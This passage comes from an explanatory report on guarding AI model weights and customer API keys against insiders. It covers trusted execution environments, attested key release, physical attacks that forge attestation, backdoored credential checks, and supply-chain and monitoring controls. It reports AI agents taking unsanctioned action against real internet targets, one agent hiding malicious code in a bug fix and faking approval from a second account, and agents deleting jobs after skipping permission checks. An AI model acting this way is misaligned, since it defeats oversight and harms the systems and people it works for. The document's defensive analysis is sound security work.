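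None of this protects the copy of the weights that exists before encryption. Training normally happens outside a TEE, so the developer ends up with the complete model in readable form. The developer can encrypt it and destroy the original, or train the model in a TEE, but the paper leaves the details of both out of scope. It also leaves out the connections between AI processors, although the largest models need many of them. If an AI processor has no protected mode, the developer can attach it to the main processor's TEE, but data then passes between them unencrypted.

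Anthropic presented the paper as part of its research and named the security of model weights as one of two main reasons for the work. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this type by mid-2027.

### Following a stored API key

The developer decides which software may receive a weight key, but the customer should decide which software may receive an API key a that the customer leaves at a gateway. The gateway's program runs in a TEE, generates skₑ and pkₑ, and sends the hospital a signed report. The hospital's software compares the measurement in the report with that of a version that the hospital or an auditor has reviewed, and sends Enc(pkₑ, a) only if they match.

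When a question arrives, the program decrypts the access key a, adds it to the request and opens an encrypted connection to OpenAI from inside the TEE. The gateway's other systems carry only encrypted messages. The program loses skₑ if it restarts, so it has to store a encrypted under a second key, which a key service releases only to a program with the same measurement. An intruder or administrator who copied the gateway's database would get nothing usable.

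The encrypted connections have to begin and end inside the TEE. If they ended at a machine on the edge of the gateway's network, staff could copy a key on its way in. OpenAI also still receives the key in readable form, and its engineers would be shut out only if OpenAI's own credential check ran in a TEE as well.

A dishonest gateway administrator may not need to learn the hospital's key to use it. If they can edit the gateway's list of users, they can add themselves to the hospital's account, and the protected program will send their questions using the hospital's key. The program's measurement will still be correct because the program is working as designed.

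### SUDP

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, address this by requiring the user to sign each use of a secret. Like Ganesan, they had AI agents in mind, and they cite an audit that found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 add-ons for agents.

In SUDP, a program called the custodian stores the user's secrets, encrypted under a key K. One of these secrets might be the hospital's API key, which an agent would use to query a model. The custodian stores K only encrypted under another key, W, which the user's passkey can recompute but the custodian doesn't keep.

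1. The agent describes the operation o: which secret to use, for what request, how many times, and until when.
2. The custodian issues a random number r that works once and expires within minutes.
3. The researcher's device displays o. If the researcher approves, the passkey recomputes W and signs

   β = H(label, r, H(o))

   where the label is a fixed text that marks the signature as belonging to this protocol.
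4. The device sends o, r, W and the signature to the custodian, encrypted so that the agent can't read W.
5. The custodian checks r and the signature, uses W to decrypt K and K to decrypt the API key, sends the request, and gives the agent only the answer.

If anyone changes o after the researcher approves it, β changes and the signature fails. Someone at the custodian who reads the database sees only encrypted data. An operator can't use the hospital's API key for their own question without the researcher's passkey, because the custodian can't decrypt the key without W.

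Yu and colleagues define seven security properties and prove that the protocol meets six of them under standard assumptions. The protocol alone doesn't protect the custodian's memory during an operation, so they recommend a TEE for that. Unprotected memory can expose more than one API key, because the custodian decrypts the user's whole store of secrets for each operation. A user can also approve an operation for unlimited repeats, an option Yu and colleagues intend for low-risk tasks such as reading an inbox. The custodian then has to keep W for as long as the approval lasts, which gives an insider much longer to look for it.

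SUDP's cryptography adds less than a millisecond to each call. Asking a person to approve each call takes far longer, so a busy research program would probably rely on approvals that cover repeated calls. SUDP works with existing services because the provider receives an ordinary API key. For the same reason, it hides nothing from the provider.

### Apple and Google

The largest systems of this kind protect customers' questions rather than keys. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone checks the servers and encrypts each request so that only those with approved, publicly logged software can read it. Apple designed the servers without a remote login that its staff could use to look at requests. It also hides the sender's identity from the system that assigns requests to servers, to prevent someone who has physically tampered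 with one server from steering a chosen person's requests to it. However, Apple makes the processor, writes the software and runs the data centre, so the only independent parties a user can rely on are the researchers who inspect the published software.

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI processors, with AMD's memory protection on the accompanying servers. Google hired the security consultancy NCC Group to examine it. NCC Group found a timing leak that could in some conditions reveal who had sent a request, and three flaws in the attestation software. Google rated the leak low-risk and set about fixing the flaws. NCC Group concluded that the design protects users' data well unless Google as an organisation decides to expose it, which is a good result for protection against a single dishonest employee.

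### EigenAI's divided key service

EigenAI combines attestation with a threshold scheme. Its operators run models for clients and publish each request and answer in encrypted form, so that others can check the work later. Alves and colleagues divide the private key that decrypts these records among n key servers, any t of which can together supply it. If someone disputes an answer, each verifier in a group starts an approved program in a TEE. Every key server independently checks the program's attestation before sending its share. The program rebuilds the private key in memory, decrypts the record, runs the model again, compares the two answers bit by bit, and erases the key. The key servers do not release shares of retired keys.

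An administrator of a single key server cannot decrypt a record. The paper also lists the operator as having no access to readable requests, but this seems inconsistent with its description of the design. The operator runs the model on the request and then encrypts the request and answer, so it must see both unless it also works inside a TEE, which the design makes optional.

Splitting the key also doesn't protect against a forged attestation. All n servers trust signatures from the same chip makers, so a forged report that passes one server's check will probably pass every server's check.

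### Two formats for encrypted weights

OPAQUE, a company unrelated to the password protocol of the same name, created the Weight Custody Manifest in an attempt to standardise the release of weight keys to customers' machines. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an Agentic AI Foundation article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes the manifest as a file that identifies a model's weights and lists the approved measurements. Both the model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, sign it. The key service has to know in advance which manifest to trust, because a customer could otherwise send one they had signed themselves.

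The manifest also requires the serving program to renew its permission at set intervals. If a renewal fails, the program must stop answering and erase its key. A builder could use this to withdraw a model from a customer, provided the program erases the key. Siddique acknowledges that the sample code can't prove that it does.

OPAQUE reports that it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). The public demonstration, however, runs the key service and the serving program as one ordinary program, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 public tests all pass, which shows that the reference code follows its own rules, but they too use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the AI processor.

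Siddique warns that an approved measurement identifies the software but doesn't make it safe. If the approved program has a function for exporting the weights, attestation won't stop anyone from using that function. This warning applies to every system described here.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an encrypted version of Safetensors, a popular file format for model weights. The owner encrypts each block of weights with a separate random key and encrypts those keys with a master key. The file also contains signed rules about who may decrypt it. Existing software can read the file's index and load only the blocks it needs.

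The format protects a file that someone copies from a disk or a download site. Zhu and colleagues assume the key service is trustworthy and leave its protection and the delivery of keys outside the paper's scope. Decryption requires only ordinary Python software, so the customer's administrator can read the keys and weights from memory unless the owner's rules require a TEE. The format offers only as much protection against the issuer's own staff as the key service does.

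### Effect on speed

TEEs slow a model far less than running it on encrypted data would. In 2024, researchers at Phala Network, which sells services based on TEEs, measured language models on Nvidia's H100 with the protected mode on and off. The slowdown was under 7% for most typical requests, and close to zero for large models and long texts. Almost all of it came from encrypting data on its way between the main processor and the AI processor. The server sends the weights to the AI processor once, when it starts, and afterwards only questions and answers pass between the two processors. Nvidia advertises nearly identical speeds with and without protection for Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

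Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to avoid TEEs for a hosted model. The engineering work and the added difficulty of debugging a live service are probably bigger obstacles.

### Physical attacks

Everything above assumes that nobody can extract the chip's signing key or read the protected memory. In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks that did one or both, using a device fitted to a server's memory.

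| Attack | Protection defeated | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | About $50 | Protected data on Intel machines, and false attestation on AMD ones |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The key with which the server signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and secret keys from AMD virtual machines |

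The TEE.fail team also used stolen keys to make an unprotected AI program appear to be running on a protected Nvidia processor. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the key taken from Intel TDX as the complete provisioning certification key, which is used to certify the machine's other attestation keys.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this sort, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. Nvidia said physical security could reduce the risk. AMD had fixed an earlier and even cheaper attack, BadRAM, with new firmware, but Battering RAM gets past that kind of defence. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a real fix requires chip makers to change the part of the processor that encrypts memory, so machines already in use will stay vulnerable.

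*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports a newer attack that uses only software to extract the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan, a server processor from 2021. AMD's chips compute their attestation keys from this secret and the firmware version, so someone who has the secret can sign a false report that a machine has the latest security fixes. A key service can refuse Milan processors, but then a data centre full of them could not run protected models.

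### What the attacks mean for data centre staff

A technician who has extracted sk_chip from one server doesn't have to touch it again. They can copy an approved measurement M from the list, generate their own key pair on a laptop, and sign

A′ = (M, firmware version, N, H(pk′))

The key service finds a valid signature, an approved measurement and a fresh N, so it encrypts the weight key for the technician. As Help Net Security points out, a valid signature doesn't prove that the signing key is still only in the chip. The technician also needs the encrypted weights, but operators often guard these less strictly because they are encrypted.

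If a key service accepts any genuine Intel or AMD chip, a thief doesn't need to work at the data centre. They could buy a server of the same type, extract its key at home and use that key. The key service can prevent this by accepting only machines that the developer or cloud provider has registered. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) has the related aim of providing assurance about which data centre a protected virtual machine is running in, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse their machines.

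These measures do not stop staff who can physically reach a registered machine. Fitting a device to the memory means taking the server out of service, which should leave a record, but technicians routinely replace faulty memory, so the record may not raise suspicion. The traditional defences are two people at the rack, cameras, sealed cases, and an inspection before a repaired server goes back into use. *TEE Anchor* notes that closely guarded data centres are harder to attack in this way, but this protects against outsiders, not authorised technicians, whom the guards will let in.

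Remote administrators are in a much weaker position than the technicians because they can't reach the protected memory without a software attack like the one on Milan. A cloud provider has far more remote administrators than it has people with access to any one rack.

The hospital's own server is the hardest case for the developer because the hospital controls the building, the cameras and the technicians. The developer would have to rely on the hospital's honesty or on hardware that a $1,000 kit can defeat. For a very dangerous model, the developer would be safer keeping the weights in a guarded building.

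### Secure weight modules

Some researchers want purpose-built hardware called a secure weight module, which would protect model weights as an HSM protects keys, by holding them in a tamper-resistant case where they could be used but not copied. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what AI security most needs. Confidential computing, the general name for work with TEEs, came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof weight module eighth. Neither was among the top six for cost-effectiveness.

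The lower ranking on cost makes sense because a weight module would have to do much more than an HSM, which protects keys of a few dozen bytes and performs simple operations on them. A module for a trillion-parameter model would need to hold about a terabyte, at one byte per parameter, and either contain the AI processors or supply them with weights at full speed. It would also have to stay cool while sealed against drills and probes. If someone could build it, the weight key would never need to leave the module, and a technician would have nowhere to attach a memory device.

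### Where the trust has moved

The trusted computing base of a system is everything that has to work correctly for the system to be secure. On an ordinary server, it includes every administrator's account. Attested key release removes most of those accounts from the trusted computing base, but it requires trusting other people instead.

This approach depends first on trusting the chip makers. An insider at Intel or AMD who could use the company's root signing key could certify a fake chip, and its reports would pass every check. The verification software described in Secret Network's *Trust Model* contains fixed copies or fingerprints of Intel's and AMD's root keys. Nvidia doesn't publish its root key, so the software downloads the current keys from Nvidia's website and relies on that web connection as well. With Apple, or with Amazon's Nitro system, the company that designs the hardware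 also runs the servers.

If the key service is an ordinary program that holds k in memory, its administrator can read k however well the hospital's server is protected. Running the key service in a TEE or splitting the key among separate organisations reduces this risk, though the physical attacks also apply to the key service's hardware.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that anyone allowed to change the key service's policy, such as by editing its list of approved programs, can in effect decrypt the weights. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* likewise says that a model provider has to trust the people who control the protected virtual machine's software and the key service's settings. An insider with this power needs no special equipment. They could write a program that saves the weight key to a file, add the program's measurement to the list, run it for a minute, and remove the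 entry. The processor would correctly report which program is running, and the key service would send the key because the list allows it.

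## Controlling who can change the serving and client software

Attestation shows which program a server is running, but people still write the serving software, build it, and decide whether to add the result to the approved list. The client software often gets less scrutiny, because the hospital installs whatever the developer supplies. An insider in any of these jobs can change the code around the cryptography without altering the cryptography itself.

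### Three useful changes for an insider

The simplest way for an engineer to collect API keys is to change the server software so that it saves each key as it arrives. The same change can collect session cookies and short-lived tokens. But if a customer such as a hospital signs its requests, the engineer gets only old signatures, which don't work for new requests.

Signatures don't help if the engineer makes the server skip the check. The changed rule might be

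accept if the credential is valid, or if H(request header) = c

where c is the hash of a string that only the engineer knows. The engineer can then get in without learning a customer's secret or adding anything to the database. A colleague who finds the line can see that something is wrong, but can't tell from c who has the string.

The engineer can also change the client so that it sends the hospital's secret back to the developer. If the private key is in a file, the client can copy it into a crash report. If the key is in a security chip, the client can't copy it but can use the chip to sign the engineer's requests. Holder-generated keys therefore give little protection against an issuer that also supplies the client. OPAQUE passwords have the same weakness, and so do blind tokens, since the client knows the blinding factor.

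The hospital can't rely on watching its network traffic for a leak. Suppose a changed client makes Schnorr signatures with a number r that looks random but follows a rule the engineer knows. The engineer can then solve s = r + e·x for the private key:

x = (s − r) / e (mod q)

In the earlier toy example, s = 3, r = 4, e = 3 and q = 11, which gives x = 7. The client has sent only one valid signature, so the hospital would have to examine the program itself to find this. It can at least do that, because the program is on its own machine, whereas it normally has no way to examine the developer's server.

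### Mozilla.ai's any-llm platform

Mozilla.ai, an AI company set up by Mozilla, offers a service that stores customers' API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. *Introducing any-llm managed platform* describes how it works.

1. When a user opens an account, code in the web page generates a key pair. The user downloads the private key as a file, and the page uploads the public key.
2. When the user adds an API key, the page encrypts it with the public key and uploads the result.
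3. When the user's program needs the API key, the server sends an encrypted challenge that only the private key can solve. If the program solves it, the server sends the encrypted API key.
4. The program decrypts the API key on the user's machine and calls the AI provider. It reports how much text it processed to Mozilla.ai, but not the questions or answers.

This is much safer than a gateway that decrypts customers' keys on its own servers. Thieves who copied the database, as they may have done at OpenCode, would get nothing they could use.

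Mozilla.ai goes further and says it can never decrypt the keys. This is true only while the web page, which Mozilla.ai's server supplies, does what the announcement describes. An engineer who can change the page could make it upload the private key in step 1 or the readable API key in step 2. The announcement describes the service as an alpha version and offers users no way to check the page's code.

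A changed page would affect only people who opened an account or added a key while it was live. A changed version of the program in step 4 would be worse because it handles the private key every time it runs. But users install that program once and can keep a version they have checked. Their browsers download the web page again at each visit, and the server could send an altered page to one user and the normal page to everyone else.

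In 2022, Meta released Code Verify, a browser extension that partly addresses this problem for WhatsApp's web version. It hashes the page's code and compares the result with a hash held by a separate company, Cloudflare. Mozilla.ai could do something similar, or it could let users generate and encrypt keys with an installed tool so that the web page never handles a secret.

### From source code to running program

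Software changes hands several times between the engineer who writes it and the machine that runs it. The usual approach is to have a separate defence for each handover.

| Link | What it does | Who can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person review | Prevents one engineer from changing the source alone | Two engineers who cooperate, or one with two accounts |
| Isolated build | Prevents engineers from swapping the program after review | Administrators of the build system |
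| Reproducible build | Detects a program that doesn't match its source | Anyone who gets bad source approved |
| Signed release | Prevents changes after the build | Whoever controls the signing key |
| Transparency log | Detects versions that nobody announced | Anyone, if nobody reads the log |
| Client that refuses unlogged versions | Prevents secret versions from running | Whoever supplies the program that does the refusing |

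Under two-person review, the system that stores the source code blocks a change until someone other than its author approves it. The system has to tie each account to a real person so that an author can't approve their own change from a second account. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several AI models, and in ten runs a model took unsanctioned action against real targets on the internet. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's report, one agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change. Requiring each reviewer to sign approvals with their own hardware key would make this much harder.

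Reviewers also miss things, especially when they have a lot of code to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude now writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's production software. If another copy of the same model reviews that code, the two may well miss the same flaws, so at least one person should read any change to the credential check.

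In an isolated build, a fresh machine fetches the reviewed source and turns it into a program. The machine has no internet connection, and engineers can't log in to it. Without an isolated build, an engineer could get harmless source approved and then release a different program. A maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool used on most Linux systems, did nearly this in 2024. The script that activated the maintainer's backdoor was in the published packages but not in the public source repository. The maintainer had spent more than two years earning the project's trust. An engineer outside the project caught the backdoor by luck, after noticing that logins had become about half a second slower.

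A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets the same program, bit for bit. Making a build reproducible takes some work because build tools often insert the time or a folder name into the program. Once it is reproducible, an outsider can build the program independently and compare its hash with that of the developer's version. If the hashes differ, someone may have tampered with the build system. This check normally detects a bad program after its release, but it can prevent the release if the developer waits for an outsider's hash to match. The outsider needs the source code, which AI developers mostly keep secret, so for serving software the outsider would have to be an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

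The developer next signs the program's hash, s = Sign(sk, H(P)), and machines run only programs with a valid signature. The signing key needs the same protection as any other master key, such as a threshold scheme or a key ceremony. A signature doesn't show that everyone received the same program, because an insider who can get two versions signed could send the legitimate one to auditors and a malicious one to the hospital.

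To expose this, the developer adds each release's hash to a public add-only log of the kind used for key transparency. The client's updater then installs a program P only if all of these hold:

- Verify(pk, H(P), s) returns yes
- H(P) is in the log
- enough independent witnesses have signed the log's current fingerprint

An insider can still release a malicious version, but doing so leaves permanent public evidence. The version will run until somebody examines the log entry and reports the problem. Requiring a wait of, say, two days between logging and installation would give reviewers a chance to catch a malicious version before it runs, but it would also delay urgent security fixes.

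The updater shouldn't come from the developer of the software it updates, or an insider could change the updater instead. The hospital could use its operating system's updater or a small open-source one. For serving software, the key service can refuse any program that isn't in the log by withholding the weight key from it.

### Settings that act like code

None of these links helps if an approved program contains a switch that turns off the check. From May 2025 to April 2026, a flag meant only for internal use kept Anthropic's filters against biological weapons from running on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that the flag also turned off the recording of suspicious traffic, so none of it reached reviewers.

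Anthropic later had a model search the conversations for harmful biology. The search found 62 conversations, not counting those from Anthropic's own teams' work and deliberate safety tests. Staff read them all and found no clearly concerning misuse. This was an accident involving safety filters, but an insider could use a similar flag on a credential check, and every program would still match its source and every signature would still be valid.

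A developer can reduce the risk by putting security settings through the same review, signing and logging as code. It could also remove such switches from the production version, which would be safer but make testing less convenient.

### Emergency access

If customers' keys are leaking, an engineer may need to act within minutes, without waiting for the normal process. Most companies therefore have an override, often called break-glass access, after the fire alarms. An insider who can use it alone can bypass every check in the normal process.

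The developer can make the override much less dangerous by limiting what it can do. Most emergencies call for cancelling credentials, shutting down a server, or returning to an earlier version of the software. None of these requires unreviewed code or a new credential, so the override needn't permit either. The earlier version must still be on the approved list, or an insider could bring back an old flaw. If an emergency requires new code, the developer can skip the waiting period but still log the code and have a second engineer review it quickly before release.

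Two people on duty, ideally from different teams, should have to approve each use of the override, and access should end automatically after about an hour. The system should record their names, the reason and every command on a machine that neither of them controls. It should write the first entry before it grants access, because someone with full access might be able to stop the recording. Someone who took no part should review the record within a day, and the developer should tell any customer whose account the override touched.

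An incident at Anthropic shows why the record has to exist before something goes wrong. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with a setting that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that nobody knew about these agents until the jobs disappeared. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it wasn't monitoring the employee's use or the agents'. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the setting.

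### Noticing a version made for one customer

An insider who wants only the hospital's secret has good reason to send a bad client only to the hospital, since one sent to everyone is more likely to be noticed. If the updater requires a log entry, the bad client has to appear in the log. An auditor would find two programs for the same release, or one that matches no published source. Customers can also compare the hashes of their installed programs. If 39 of 40 biology customers have one hash for version 4.2 and the hospital has another, somebody should investigate the difference.

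The developer can make such targeting harder by letting customers download updates without identifying themselves. If the download server can't identify the hospital, it can't send a special version only to the hospital.

The insider could instead put the attack in everyone's version and activate it only for the hospital:

if H(account name) = c, send the private key

All customers would then have the same hash. A reviewer could find this line in the source, though the hash hides the target's name. The instruction would be harder to find if the program fetched it from the developer's server after installation, because the logged program would contain no reference to the hospital. The client should therefore never download and run code outside the updater, and settings from the server should control only harmless things, such as colours or language.

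### RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft

Most discussion of insiders at AI companies uses the five security levels from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The top level, SL5, is meant to withstand the most capable states, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to reach it. RAND's researchers also identified 38 attack vectors and estimated how feasible each would be, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

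*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out specific controls for that level. The preliminary draft covers only measures that companies need to start planning years ahead. It assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion, and mainly concerns developers whose AI is close to automating AI research.

The draft places model weights in "weight enclaves", isolated systems inside a network with no outside connections. Only tested and signed code may run there, and engineers can't write and run code interactively. The AI processors themselves have to check signatures, even on the small programs that carry out individual calculations. The developer also has to prevent attackers from combining approved operations to leak data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current products can't prevent this.

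Operations on the weights need two people, at least one from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The draft also emphasises two-person approval for operations on the keys that protect the weights. The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. The developer repeats background checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against states and suggest that companies may need government help.

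A physical limit on outgoing data is one of the draft's strongest protections for weights, but it doesn't protect keys. At one megabit a second, a terabyte of weights would take about three months to leave the enclave, while a 256-bit weight key would take less than a thousandth of a second. The draft therefore also requires a protected key store inside each AI processor that the host computer can't read.

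AI agents may write and run experiments without full human review, but only in confined environments outside the enclaves, so that they can't run their own code next to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as a distinct kind of insider threat, but leave measures aimed specifically at these models to later versions.

The draft addresses emergencies only by repeating a general caution from NIST that two-person approval can be risky when safety depends on an immediate response. It requires tamper-evident records of attestation, but not reproducible builds or a public log. This approach makes sense for a closed network whose users all work for the developer, but it wouldn't help the hospital, which has to rely on software it can't inspect.

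### NIST's draft on AI data centres

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) takes a broader and less demanding approach. The draft, SP 800-239, was open for public comment from July to September 2026. It analyses threats and suggests solutions, but doesn't set detailed requirements. It counts AI agents as insiders, alongside employees, contractors and administrators, because they act autonomously.

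Two of its suggestions apply directly to changes to the serving software. The first is that a person should give final approval before a model goes into production. The second is that developers should closely guard the AI gateway, which receives requests and sends them to the right servers, because everything passes through it. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging requests there to catch abuse, which is reasonable as long as the developer keeps credentials out of the logs.

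Guo and Tomlinson say that AI data centres lack established security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) similarly found that the common standards work well for ordinary data centres but were not written for AI training. As a result, developers either treat their systems as ordinary ones or improvise.

### What the developers have promised

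Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter insider measures are mostly industry recommendations, and they apply once AI can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic recommends that even malicious employees with the highest level of access should then get little help in causing a catastrophe. It thinks this will probably require restrictions and monitoring that cover everyone up to the chief executive, but says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

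For that stage, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. This would help catch an engineer who changed the credential check, though mainly after the change.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company protects unreleased weights with encryption, approval by several people and detailed logging. It also says OpenAI screens and trains employees and contractors and monitors for unusual activity. It doesn't say how many people must approve an action, or whether the same rule covers changes to serving software.

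METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 policies, including Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and lists measures to keep unauthorised people away from model weights as a common element. Version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2025, recommends security levels modelled on RAND's for particular dangerous capabilities. Like the other two companies' policies, it focuses much more on stolen weights than on customers' credentials.

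### What they have reported doing

Anthropic has published the most about its actual practice, including its failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls on model weights, including two-party approval for access, a list of programs allowed to run, hardware security keys, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. The public version leaves out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well two-party approval works. Despite these controls, the report puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, and Anthropic says no leading developer can stop them.

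Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says the company has cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. The company now blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and software reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These steps are useful, and the cut in standing access directly reduces the number of insiders who could reach a key.

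The same summer's disclosures show that its monitoring had large gaps. For one category of internal AI traffic, a monitor checked only 0.2% of exchanges. If an agent made 50 such requests and the monitor sampled at random, the chance that it would check at least one is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 10%

Anthropic said at the end of August that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents by its most advanced models.

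Anthropic has also disclosed that contractors with insider access at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was available to them without its biology filters for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it in April 2026, but it learned from an outside tip. The Next Web reports that nobody reached model weights or customer data.

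OpenAI relies more on outside audits and certifications as evidence. Like IANA's audits, these can't rule out two trusted engineers agreeing to get around the controls. The lack of similar reports from other companies doesn't show that they have fewer problems, since failures can go unnoticed or unpublished. Anthropic found its filter failure only after eleven months and chose to publish it.

### Can such controls bind executives?

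An engineer who wants to change the credential check needs a colleague's approval. But a chief executive could order the change, replace a reviewer who refused, or rewrite the rule that requires a review.

People who think controls can still work point out that an executive would have to do this in front of witnesses. An executive who wanted to steal a key would probably choose a method that involved fewer people. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. Staff can report violations anonymously, and at least 200 employees see the full risk reports. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees material changes.

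Sceptics reply that the people these controls are meant to restrain have too much say over them. Anthropic's chief executive and policy officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The company issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In May 2025 it excluded more kinds of insider from its ASL-3 security standard, eight days before announcing that ASL-3 protections were in place. OpenAI allows itself 30 days to publish a material change. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomes the idea of controls that reach the chief executive but doubts that the policy will make Anthropic follow its own advice to the industry.

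The sceptics seem right about written policies, which mostly make an override visible and embarrassing. Technical controls can do more if they depend on people the executive can't dismiss. An executive can't order the hospital's updater to accept an unlogged client, or order an outside custodian to help sign a release. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework describes an outside veto of this kind over changes to the serving software.
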